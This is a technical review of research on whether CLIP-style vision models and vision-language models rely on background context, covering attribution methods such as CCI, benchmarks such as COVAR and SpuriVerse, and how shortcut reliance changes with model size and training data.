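Attention methods are based on the weights that a Vision Transformer uses to pass information between patches. Attention rollout combines the weights from every layer to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the CLS token, the model's summary element. A large weight shows that information passed, but not whether it counted for or against the answer.

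Masking methods are the most similar to the background swap because they hide part of the picture and measure how the score changes. One of them, RISE, hides many random parts in turn. The resulting attribution map can depend on whether the hidden area is filled with black, noise or blur.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

*Concept Regions Matter* introduces Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), a masking method for CLIP that needs no further training of the model. CCI first groups a picture's patches into seven clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. In a photograph of a bear, one cluster might cover the animal, another the grass and a third the sky. The choice of seven matters little, since the paper's supplement reports nearly the same deletion scores (described below) for three to ten clusters.

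CCI then hides one cluster at a time. It leaves the pixels as they are and blocks attention to the cluster's patches, so that the CLS token can collect nothing from them. The similarity between the image and the text of a label usually falls as a result:

fall for a cluster = similarity with all patches − similarity with the cluster hidden,

weight of a cluster = its fall / the sum of the falls for all clusters.

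Suppose the similarity between a picture and "polar bear" is 0.30. It drops to 0.21 when the bear is hidden and to 0.27 when the grass is hidden, but stays at 0.30 when the sky is hidden. The drops are 0.09, 0.03 and 0, so the bear gets a weight of 0.75, the grass 0.25 and the sky 0. The heat map gives each patch the weight of its cluster.

To find the source of an error, the researchers make the map for the label that the model wrongly chose. They use a program called GroundedSAM to outline the foreground and the background, then measure the map's overlap with each as intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. They count an error as background-driven if this value is higher for the background than for the foreground.

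Blocking attention avoids the artificial patches that other masking methods add. But the model never processed images with a whole region missing during training, so some of the fall in similarity may come from this disruption. Hiding a large cluster probably disrupts the model more than hiding a small one, which would tend to overstate the background's influence.

It is also unclear where the blocking happens. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes it at every layer, but the supplement describes it only in the last transformer block. If the supplement is right, the patches have already exchanged information in earlier layers. A patch on the bear may then carry information about the grass, which CCI would credit to the bear. Bersch and colleagues' results on pasted objects gave some reason to suspect this kind of mixing.

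### Deletion and insertion scores

Two standard tests measure whether a heat map marks the regions the model's predictions depend on. In the deletion test, researchers replace pixels with random noise, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the model's accuracy after each step. If the map is good, accuracy falls quickly. In the insertion test, they start from a blank canvas and reveal the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes accuracy rise quickly. Each step changes about 0.5% of the pixels, so 100 steps change about half the picture. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, roughly the average accuracy over the steps.

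The table gives scores on ImageNet for a ViT-B/16, based on the model's first answer and on maps made for the correct label.

| Method | Family | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| MaskCLIP | Masking | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Gradients | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | Masking | 0.181 | 0.418 |

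CCI also did best on matching pictures with captions. When the task was to return the right picture for a caption in the top five results, its deletion score was 0.106, compared with 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP.

These scores are good evidence that CCI finds regions that matter to CLIP, but weaker evidence that it divides the credit correctly between object and background, because nobody knows the correct division for a real photograph. According to the supplement, on Waterbirds pictures that CLIP misclassified, CCI put an average of 0.164 of its attention on the background, compared with 0.042 for another method, TextSpan. The researchers take this as a sign that CCI is better at diagnosing reliance on the background, but without a known answer the lower number could be the right one. In a study with 41 participants, people preferred CCI's maps to those of three other methods in 91.2% of comparisons.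 This shows that the maps mark the features people would use, but a model may use others.

### The challenge to CounterAnimal

*Concept Regions Matter* argues that the fall in accuracy between CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs does not necessarily come from the background, and uses CCI to check. A CLIP ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of its errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones.

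Background-driven errors make up a similar share of all errors in both groups, but the hard group has a higher error rate. Multiplying each group's share by its error rate gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. These errors are about two thirds more common in the hard group, but they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups.

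Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar that the model called a cheetah while the model's map was centered on the animal. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, the correct and predicted classes and asked whether they look alike. By this count, 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal were between look-alike classes, compared with 46.6% on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that differences in pose, as in the flamingo photographs, explain some of the hard group's errors.

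If this analysis is right, CounterAnimal mostly measures how hard the animals are to recognize, and the drop is weak evidence about context. But CCI measures how much each region adds to the similarity with one label, while the model's answer depends on the difference in similarity between labels. Suppose a polar bear on grass has a similarity of 0.28 with "brown bear" and 0.27 with "polar bear". Hiding the animal lowers the "brown bear" similarity by 0.09 and hiding the grass lowers it by 0.03, so the map for "brown bear" centers on the animal. The error counts as foreground-driven, and GPT-4o would surely classify the two bears as similar. Yet if hiding the grass lowers the "polar bear" similarity by only 0.01, the model without the grass would have scored 0.25 for "brown bear" and 0.26 for "polar bear" and given the right answer, so the grass decided the outcome even though it contributed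 only a quarter of the map.

This is likely to matter most in confusions between similar species, because their scores are close and a small effect from the background can reverse their order. The background may therefore have caused some of the errors in the 60.4%. The GPT-4o labels can't identify these cases, since the prompt contains only the two class names and not the photograph.

The outlines cause a second undercount of context-driven errors. The GroundedSAM prompt includes both the class name and "foreground objects", so a distracting object counts as foreground. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP called a polar bear a bucket because it focused on a bucket in the picture. CCI records this as a foreground-driven error, although the bucket is part of the bear's context. Small pasted objects often misled the CLIP model in Qu and Xie's tests, so errors of this kind may be common.

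The figure of about 7% is therefore better read as the share of errors in which CLIP responded mainly to the background. It underestimates the share that would disappear with a more typical background. A map of the difference between the two labels' similarities would give a closer estimate of that share.

### COVAR and the effect of object size

The researchers then built a benchmark, COVAR, in which the background and other factors vary separately. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place every object on 20 new backgrounds, from a railway track to a living room. Participants in the human study gave the edits 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. The researchers also made 11 further versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures, for a total of 396,000. Four of the versions shrink the object within a larger scene, two show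 it from another viewpoint, and the others flip, rotate, shift or crop the picture.

Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original ImageNet pictures, but the drop varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams). The pattern was broadly similar for other CLIP models, which the researchers take as a sign that it comes mostly from the classes rather than from any one model. Exceptions included the barn spider, for which accuracy fell by about 80 points with a ViT-B/32 and 20 with the ViT-B/16.

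The background drove 15.6% of the ViT-B/16's errors on these pictures, more than double its share on CounterAnimal. Two of the other changes lowered accuracy much further, with different effects on the source of the errors:

| Pictures (OpenAI's ViT-B/16) | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2 | 15.6 |
| New background, cropped | 54.8 | 13.1 |
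| New background, other viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0 | 33.9 |

A new viewpoint and a smaller object hurt performance about equally, but only the smaller object raised the share of errors driven by the background. In one example, CLIP recognized an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller.

*Concept Regions Matter* describes this as increased reliance on the background. In the additive formula, shrinking the object lowers *s*, because fewer of its details are visible, but does not change *w*. The background then outweighs the object more often, so background-driven errors can increase even though the model gives the background the same weight as before.

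Part of the rise may also come from the method. The researchers enlarged the scene by a factor of up to 8. If that factor applies to the width, an object that once filled the picture would, at the largest scale, span fewer than two of the 14 patches across a ViT-B/16's input and less than one of the seven across a ViT-B/32's. A cluster of patches can hardly separate an object that small from its surroundings, so the cluster's map will tend to overlap with the background regardless of what the model uses. This may explain why the share was highest, at 50.7%, for one ViT-B/32.

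### Background-driven errors as a share of all pictures

The researchers tested 18 models on COVAR, including OpenAI and OpenCLIP versions of CLIP and several SigLIP models. They report that larger models were more accurate but still made many errors caused by the background, and conclude that scaling alone does not remove reliance on the background.

The share of errors caused by the background is hard to compare between models with different error rates, because it can rise merely when a model makes fewer errors of other kinds. Multiplying this share by the total error rate gives the proportion of all pictures that the model gets wrong because of the background. This is valid only if the published shares are shares of errors, which the short workshop version of *Concept Regions Matter* confirms by defining the number as the fraction of background-driven errors. The fine-grained share published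 beside it also reaches 54.4% for a model that gets only 34.8% of the pictures wrong, which would be impossible for a share of all pictures.

The table covers 12 of the models. The last two columns are products of published numbers and do not appear in the paper.

| Model and training data | Total error, new backgrounds (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven errors (% of pictures) | The same with smaller objects (% of pictures) |
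|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 52.1 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 29.8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 47.8 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 43.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | 42.4 | 15.3 | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 40.3 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 39.8 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 23.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 38.4 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/32 at 256 pixels, DataComp-1B | 44.2 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 38.4 |
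| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 44.3 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 22.2 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 37.8 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 20.4 |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 40.9 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 36.8 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 18.2 |

The total error rate falls from 52% for OpenAI's smallest transformer to 42% for its best. Background-driven errors fall only from 7.3% to 6.5% of pictures, which is less than one point of the ten-point improvement. The LAION-2B models allow a cleaner comparison because they share training data, patch size and resolution. Among them, the much larger ViT-bigG has a total error rate about two points lower than ViT-L, but background-driven errors stay at 6.8%.

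If larger models gave context less weight, background-driven errors should fall faster than the others, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. Stronger object evidence is a better explanation, since most of the improvement is in errors about the object, but it doesn't fit perfectly, because a model with stronger object evidence should also be misled by backgrounds less often. Larger models may also recognize backgrounds better, as the more accurate ImageNet networks did in Xiao and colleagues' tests, and the two gains may roughly cancel out. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little in any case, because the 33,000 pictures come from only 1,650 originals.

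For smaller objects, by contrast, total error for the LAION-2B models falls by 3.4 points from ViT-L to ViT-bigG, and fewer background-driven errors account for 3.1 of those points. A larger backbone therefore does seem to help when the object is small relative to the scene. The maps can't show whether it finds the object more reliably or gives less weight to the scene, and they are least reliable for objects of this size.

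### Curated data and patch size

*Concept Regions Matter* also claims that models trained on curated data, such as DataComp-1B, rely less on the background. It supports this by noting that the background still drives about 30% to 33% of errors with smaller objects in large models such as ViT-bigG and the ViT-H trained on DFN-5B. But the shares for the DataComp ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are 30.5% and 30.2%, which is hardly different. DFN-5B is also a filtered collection, so the comparison doesn't separate curated from uncurated data.

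Comparing models with the same backbone is a fairer test of training data. For the ViT-L/14, the background-driven share of errors on new backgrounds is 15.7% with both DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. With smaller objects, the share is about 30% with the curated DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, 30.1% with OpenAI's data and 35.5% with LAION-2B. For the ViT-H/14, DFN-5B and LAION-2B are almost equal on new backgrounds (16.2% and 16.4%) but differ by 4.4 points with smaller objects. Curated data has a modest advantage over LAION-2B, mainly for small objects, and no clear advantage over OpenAI's data.

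The ViT-B/32 models show the opposite pattern. The DataComp model's share is 23.6%, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's, and it is also higher with smaller objects (50.7% compared with 38.2%). The claim about curated data therefore depends on which models are compared. This agrees with the mixed results for curation on UrbanCars and, after conversion to log-odds, on CounterAnimal.

The evidence on patch size is somewhat more consistent. Among the DataComp models, going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches lowers the share from 23.6% to 14.2%. OpenAI's models also do better with 16-pixel patches when objects are smaller, at 33.9% compared with 38.2%. But on new backgrounds alone, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has the slightly lower share, so the paper overstates its case when it calls the benefit of small patches consistent.

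### Noise on the object or on the background

Another way to attribute an answer to the object or the background is to damage one of them and measure how much accuracy falls. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) did this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each picture. The researchers then added random noise to the object or the background at seven strengths and measured accuracy at each.

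If a model loses more accuracy from noise on the object than from noise on the background, it depends more on the object. The size of the difference can mislead in the same way as the background gap, so Moayeri and colleagues divide it by the largest difference possible. With *a*₁ as the accuracy under background noise, *a*₂ as the accuracy under object noise and *m* as their average,

relative foreground sensitivity = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (2 × the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*).

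A model that scores 80% and 60% has a sensitivity of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. One that scores 95% and 85% has a sensitivity of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so it counts as more dependent on the object even though the gap between its scores is half as large. The differences in log-odds, 0.98 and 1.21, give the same ranking.

CLIP models had lower relative foreground sensitivity than models trained with class labels, among both ResNets and transformers. So did a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern among only the models with about 23 million parameters, a group that did not include CLIP's transformers. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered this sensitivity in ordinary Vision Transformers, in line with most of the COVAR results.

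On this measure, CLIP models depended on the background more than models trained in older ways, which counts against the explanation that larger models use context less. However, Moayeri and colleagues kept each model's image network fixed and trained a new final layer on the RIVAL10 pictures, rather than testing CLIP zero-shot. Ships in those pictures are usually on water, so the new layer could learn to use the water. Similarly, Radford and colleagues' version of CLIP lost most of its robustness after the same kind of training on ImageNet. In a transformer, noisy background patches can also interfere with the patches on the object, in addition to removing a cue.

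One comparison suggests that training data plays a role. Vision Transformers pretrained on the full ImageNet collection had much higher foreground sensitivity than DeiT models, which have the same basic design but were trained only on the standard 1,000 classes. Broader pretraining could explain the difference, but Moayeri and colleagues suspect the cause is the heavy alteration of training images that DeiT uses to compensate for having less data.

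The study also gives a reason to distrust heat maps. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps for the same models matched the outlined objects. The average match was similar across models whose sensitivity to noise differed widely. ResNets trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all, yet their maps matched the objects well. A map can therefore center on the object even when the model's answer depends heavily on the background. CCI's maps may agree better with noise tests, since CCI did much better than Grad-CAM in the deletion test. Neither study makes that comparison.

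### Correct answers that depend on context

Error shares also leave out every picture that the model got right. The workshop version of *Concept Regions Matter* notes that a model can rely on the background and still answer correctly, and the longer version shows a water ouzel that CLIP identified from the surrounding water. Correct answers based on the background may be far more common than errors caused by it, as they were for Xiao and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network.

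This limits what can be inferred about context use from the steady 6% to 7% in COVAR. If a larger model stopped using water to identify water ouzels because it had learned to recognize the bird itself, it would rely less on context, but its answers on those pictures would still be correct and its background-driven errors would stay the same. A model could also come to use backgrounds more without making more of these errors, if it did so only where backgrounds help.

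The first case is less of a worry with COVAR's random backgrounds, because the scene rarely helps there and a model that relies on it should be wrong more often. For ordinary photographs, the analysis lacks a count of correct answers whose maps fall mainly on the background. CCI could provide this count without modification, since its procedure for classifying errors works equally well on correct answers. The count would still be affected by errors from GroundedSAM, whose outlines had an average overlap of 0.93 with those in an annotated ImageNet set, where 1 is a perfect match.

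## What each explanation implies for shortcut learning in larger models

Reduced context use, broader coverage and stronger object evidence all raise accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but the ways a larger model can still fail differ for each. In the formula *s* − *w* × *b* from the polar bear example, reduced context use lowers *w*, broader coverage lowers *b* and stronger object evidence raises *s*.

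If the gains come mainly from coverage, the model still fails where its training data pairs a class with a single scene, as with the polar bear in the forest. Tests built around older models' shortcuts also overstate its robustness, because new data may have removed those shortcuts and left others that no test covers. On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet classifier went from the smallest drop in accuracy to the largest when the hard photographs were chosen using a different model.

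If larger models give less weight to context in general, they should also resist shortcuts based on cues that nobody varied in the training data or thought to test.

If larger models cope better because they get stronger evidence from the object, shortcut errors should return when the object is small, blurred or ambiguous. Suppose a clear view of a bear adds 4.0 to the log-odds of the right answer, but a distant view adds only 1.0. Grass still subtracts 2.94, so the total falls from +1.06 to −1.94, and the right answer gets a probability of 13%. CLIP makes more background-driven errors on COVAR's smaller objects, which fits this prediction.

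### Shortcuts in models that see and write

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that choose a label. Vision-language models instead write an answer to a question about an image, usually by joining an image network to a language model. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image network, so it may inherit CLIP's reliance on context.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in such models by examining their mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice image questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which errors a misleading feature could explain, which left 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of these. In one example, a person holding an umbrella might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is visible.

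To check that the feature caused the error, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it for each question, without changing the right answer. They kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 shortcut patterns, each with the original question and ten generated images with the misleading feature. The most prominent thing in the picture misled the model in 37% of the patterns, and objects that often appear together misled it in 33%.

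Some of the 124 patterns may have passed the check by chance. With ten images on each side, a model guessing at random with 50% accuracy would show a drop of at least 30 points about 13% of the time, and any of three models could pass the question.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. None scored above 37.9% on the original questions, where guessing would give 40.7%. Scores ranged from 23.4% to 51.5% on the generated images and from 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows the models that can be compared by size, with parameter counts in billions (B) where public.

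| Model | Original questions (%) | Generated images with the misleading feature (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |

The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions and worse on those with a misleading feature, while the two Qwen models scored about the same on the generated images. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o mini on those images, but OpenAI has not published their sizes. The original questions are unfair to GPT-4o because they come from its own errors, and every model's score on them has a standard error of about 4 points. These results resemble those on UrbanCars, where larger models also gained little when an accompanying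 object was misleading.

The large gap between ordinary and misleading questions does not measure the effect of the shortcuts, because the two sets contain different questions. The generated images without the misleading feature would be a better control because they are paired with the same questions as the misleading images, but Yang and colleagues used them only to select the patterns.

It is unusual for a larger model to do worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 vision-language models from four families on 29,386 questions. The smaller of two related models got at least five more answers right on a type of question in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In one of these, a jigsaw task, Molmo 2 scored 79.3% with 4 billion parameters and 58.7% with 8 billion. Chance probably explains some of the cases, and the study did not test for shortcuts, but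 it shows that a model with a better average can still do worse on a particular skill.

### Training on some patterns and testing on others

SpuriVerse also allows a direct test of whether robustness carries over to new patterns. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 70% of the patterns, monitored training on another 10%, and tested the models on the remaining 20%, about 25 patterns. The table gives accuracy on the original questions for these unseen patterns, and on ordinary questions.

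| Further training | Unseen patterns: Llama 11B (%) | Unseen patterns: Qwen 7B (%) | Ordinary questions: Llama 11B (%) | Ordinary questions: Qwen 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original questions for other patterns | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images for other patterns | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
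| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on patterns that the models had not seen. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts. If so, training on varied data could lower *w* even for contexts absent from the data, which we would not expect if the data helped only with the contexts it covers.

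However, both models did better on the misleading questions than on ordinary ones, by 23 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. A model that had only become better at looking at the right part of the picture should not lose that much accuracy on ordinary questions. In SpuriVerse, the answer suggested by the most obvious feature is always wrong, so a model could do well by learning to avoid that answer. This would be a new shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Yang and colleagues instead take the loss as a sign that models normally rely on shortcuts for part of their accuracy. Both effects may be present.

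Changing only the instructions also helped. When Yang and colleagues told the models to describe any misleading features before answering and then not to rely on them, GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated images rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, and it lost only 2 points on ordinary questions. So the model could often identify the right answer but did not give that evidence enough weight, much like the transformers in Bersch and colleagues' study that found the object and still gave the wrong answer.

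### Scenes from which the object is missing

A scene without its usual object, like the picture of grass alone in the polar bear example, shows how strongly the background influences a model. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a vision-language model has to say whether an object is in a picture that contains the object's usual surroundings but not the object itself. The model wrongly answered "yes" for 61.2% of pictures that showed only the background, 64.8% of those from which an editing program had removed the object, and 56.0% of unedited pictures with a typical background cue.

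These figures alone do not show how much the background contributed, because a model may also answer "yes" too readily. The paper's results on POPE, a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, imply that the three models in the study wrongly answered "yes" for about 19% to 23% of absent objects when the test picked the objects at random. The fitting background therefore seems to raise the rate from about 20% to 60%, or by 1.8 in log-odds. This comparison is rough because the pictures differ and the paper does not identify the model in the first test.

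The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether a much larger model would do better, but it does show that shortcuts remain in models released as recently as 2026. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of object present or absent and background cue present or absent, was 32.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-9B.

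The study's main purpose was to remove these shortcuts by unlearning, which is further training that makes chosen answers less likely. The most successful version lowered the probability of "yes" for pictures with the background cue but no object, while preserving it for pictures with the object but no strong cue. Worst-group accuracy rose to 59–63% for all three models. The rate of wrong "yes" answers in the missing-object test fell to about 12–23% across the different versions.

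### Traces of the camera

Testing whether robustness carries over to shortcuts that nobody varied requires a cue that the builders of the training data did not have in mind. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied such a cue, the faint patterns that cameras and image compression leave in a picture's pixels. These patterns are barely visible to people but can predict what a picture shows. In LAION, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

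These traces cover the object as well as the background, so they are not context in the way a background is. They are still a shortcut, because they stop predicting the label when the pictures come from other cameras or programs.

Stojnić and colleagues first varied the strength of the shortcut in ImageNet. They defined 22 JPEG compression settings and assigned one to each class. Each training picture then got its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. As this probability rose, the trained networks carried more information about compression, and a picture's compression interfered more with recognizing its content. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing, although the experiment added no link between resizing and the classes.

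CLIP models were trained on three subsets of LAION, each with 6.4 million captioned web images. One subset kept the natural connection between cameras and topics, one strengthened it, and one weakened it. The model trained on the strengthened subset was the most easily distracted by differences between cameras, and the one trained on the weakened subset was usually the least distracted and recognized content best.

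As the coverage explanation predicts, the models relied more on the shortcut when the correlation was stronger, even though all three subsets had the same number of pictures. Broader data did not automatically remove this reliance. Networks trained on the full ImageNet collection were more sensitive to compression traces than those trained on the standard 1,000 classes, and compression was more strongly related to class in the full collection. Released CLIP and SigLIP models were also sensitive to these traces, so training on billions of web pictures has not made models generally insensitive to shortcuts.

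But a remedy for one trace did carry over to others. Stojnić and colleagues added a small layer to released models and trained it to hide JPEG settings. This also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type, without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures. Li's work on UrbanCars had found that reducing one shortcut can instead make a model rely more on another. The remedy probably carried over because camera traces are all fine patterns in the pixels, while a city background and a traffic light have little in common. A model may therefore have a separate weight *w* for each family of cues rather than one for all context.

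### The argument that larger models rely on shortcuts more

Before CLIP, there was a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be worse in unusual settings. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterized models, which are large enough to fit every training example without error. They trained networks of increasing width to recognize blonde hair in CelebA, giving the rare groups more weight so that all groups counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the pictures in its worst group, while the widest networks misclassified more than 60%, although they made fewer errors on average. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

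Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to memorize. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 2,700 of 3,000 training pictures. A model that uses the background needs to memorize only the other 300. Now suppose the object is too unclear to settle the answer in 16% of the pictures, the share in their proof when the noise in the object cue is as large as its signal. A model that uses the object has to memorize about 480 pictures. Training tends to produce the solution that needs less memorization, so a model with room to memorize uses the background. A small model cannot memorize the 300 exceptions and has to learn from the object to get them right.

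In a simplified linear setting, a large enough model provably gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model with no room to memorize gets less than a quarter wrong. The proof requires extreme conditions, in which at most one in about 2,000 training examples is an exception to the usual pairing of object and background, and the background cue is much clearer than the object cue. In simulations, larger size also hurt under milder conditions, but only if the exceptions were rare enough and the background cue was informative enough.

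When the two kinds of picture were equally common, larger models did better in the worst group than all smaller ones. In the example above, a model using the background would then have to memorize 1,500 pictures instead of 300, so using the object would require less memorization. Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA similarly by discarding pictures from the common groups until only 3.4% of the data remained. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Changing the proportions helped far more than keeping the extra pictures, which agrees with the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found when they mixed web sources.

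The harm from size also depended on giving rare groups more weight in training. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group errors at every model size under ordinary training. Pham, Chan and colleagues examined ordinary training in more detail in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), using several kinds of image network and the language model BERT. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Models pretrained on other data improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but not on CelebA. Models trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

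Pretraining on varied data might avoid the problem for several reasons. It can make the object cue clearer, so that using the object requires less memorization. Web data may also contain more exceptions to each shortcut, so a model would have to memorize more examples to rely on it. And a CLIP model trained on billions of pairs, many with vague captions, probably cannot fit its training data perfectly, so the theory may not apply to it. Nobody has tested these possibilities separately for CLIP. Pretraining is not a sufficient defense, because Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models used the embeddings of a pretrained network and still had the problem.

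Later evidence suggests that increasing model size can improve worst-group accuracy without reducing reliance on the shortcut. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but did not change the gap between them. When both accuracies are above 50% and rise by the same number of percentage points, the gap grows in log-odds. This is more consistent with the models getting stronger evidence from the sentences themselves than with the shortcut becoming weaker.

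### Language models of different sizes

Some cues in text play the same role as backgrounds in images. A surname may suggest a birthplace, or the form of a question may suggest its subject. Two studies from 2025 planted such cues in the training data and compared models of different sizes.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. They varied how often a surname determined an attribute and trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about these people. They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the data. The stronger the connection between surnames and attributes, the less accurately the models recalled facts about people in the data, and the less often they answered "I don't know" about people who were not. Larger models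 were affected as much as smaller ones.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open language models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first trained the models further on 21,606 examples in which each subject, such as countries or occupations, had its own sentence pattern. Then they asked for facts about a subject in its usual pattern and in another subject's pattern. The last column of the table converts the accuracies to log-odds.

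| Parameters | Usual pattern (%) | Another subject's pattern (%) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 42 | 2.91 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 2.40 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 3.16 |

The gap shows no trend with size. On reworded sentences from the usual subject, the largest model was 84% accurate and the smallest 53%. But when the reworded sentences came from another subject, the largest model's accuracy fell by 34 points and the smallest's by 9. As in the image experiments, the larger model read the content better but did not rely less on the shortcut.

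The pattern therefore matches the image results in one respect, because in both cases larger models keep a correlation that persists in their training data. Both studies planted strong correlations, so they do not measure how much the more varied text of ordinary pretraining weakens shortcuts. The OLMo-2 results show that broad pretraining does not protect a model from a shortcut in later, narrower training. CLIP models were equally vulnerable when Wang, Lin and colleagues trained them further on colored backgrounds.

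Evidence from natural text gives some reason to expect similar effects in much larger models. Wang, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models factual questions, and checked how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 were more confident when the names appeared together more often, even when their answers were wrong. This does not prove that the shared articles caused the errors, and the researchers did not compare different sizes of the same model on this test.

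### When using context is reasonable

All these tests penalize the use of context because they consist of cases in which it misleads. On ordinary pictures, context often helps, as snow did for the polar bear. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a simplified prediction problem, relying on a misleading cue can improve accuracy on new data that resembles the training data.

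The usefulness of context depends on how clearly the object is visible. Suppose a distant animal in a blurred photograph gives only +0.2 in log-odds towards polar bear, a probability of 55%. If 95% of the polar bears in such photographs are on snow, a model that follows the background gets 95% of them right. In a zoo where only half are on snow, it gets 50% right and would do better to ignore the background. When a clear view gives +4.0, the background doesn't change the answer in either place, because the evidence from the animal outweighs even a grass background. An ideal model would therefore use context mainly when the object is unclear, and only where the usual connection between object and context still holds.

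Using context less also caused some errors in the unlearning study. On three tests of the LLaVA model, unlearning corrected 2,746 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. The new errors mainly concerned objects that were small, distant, partly hidden or ambiguous, for which the background would have helped. These counts should be treated with caution, because the paper gives the accuracy after unlearning on one of the tests, MM-SpuBench, as 78.3% in this analysis and 71.9% elsewhere. The number of new errors also looks small partly because the tests focus on errors that context causes.

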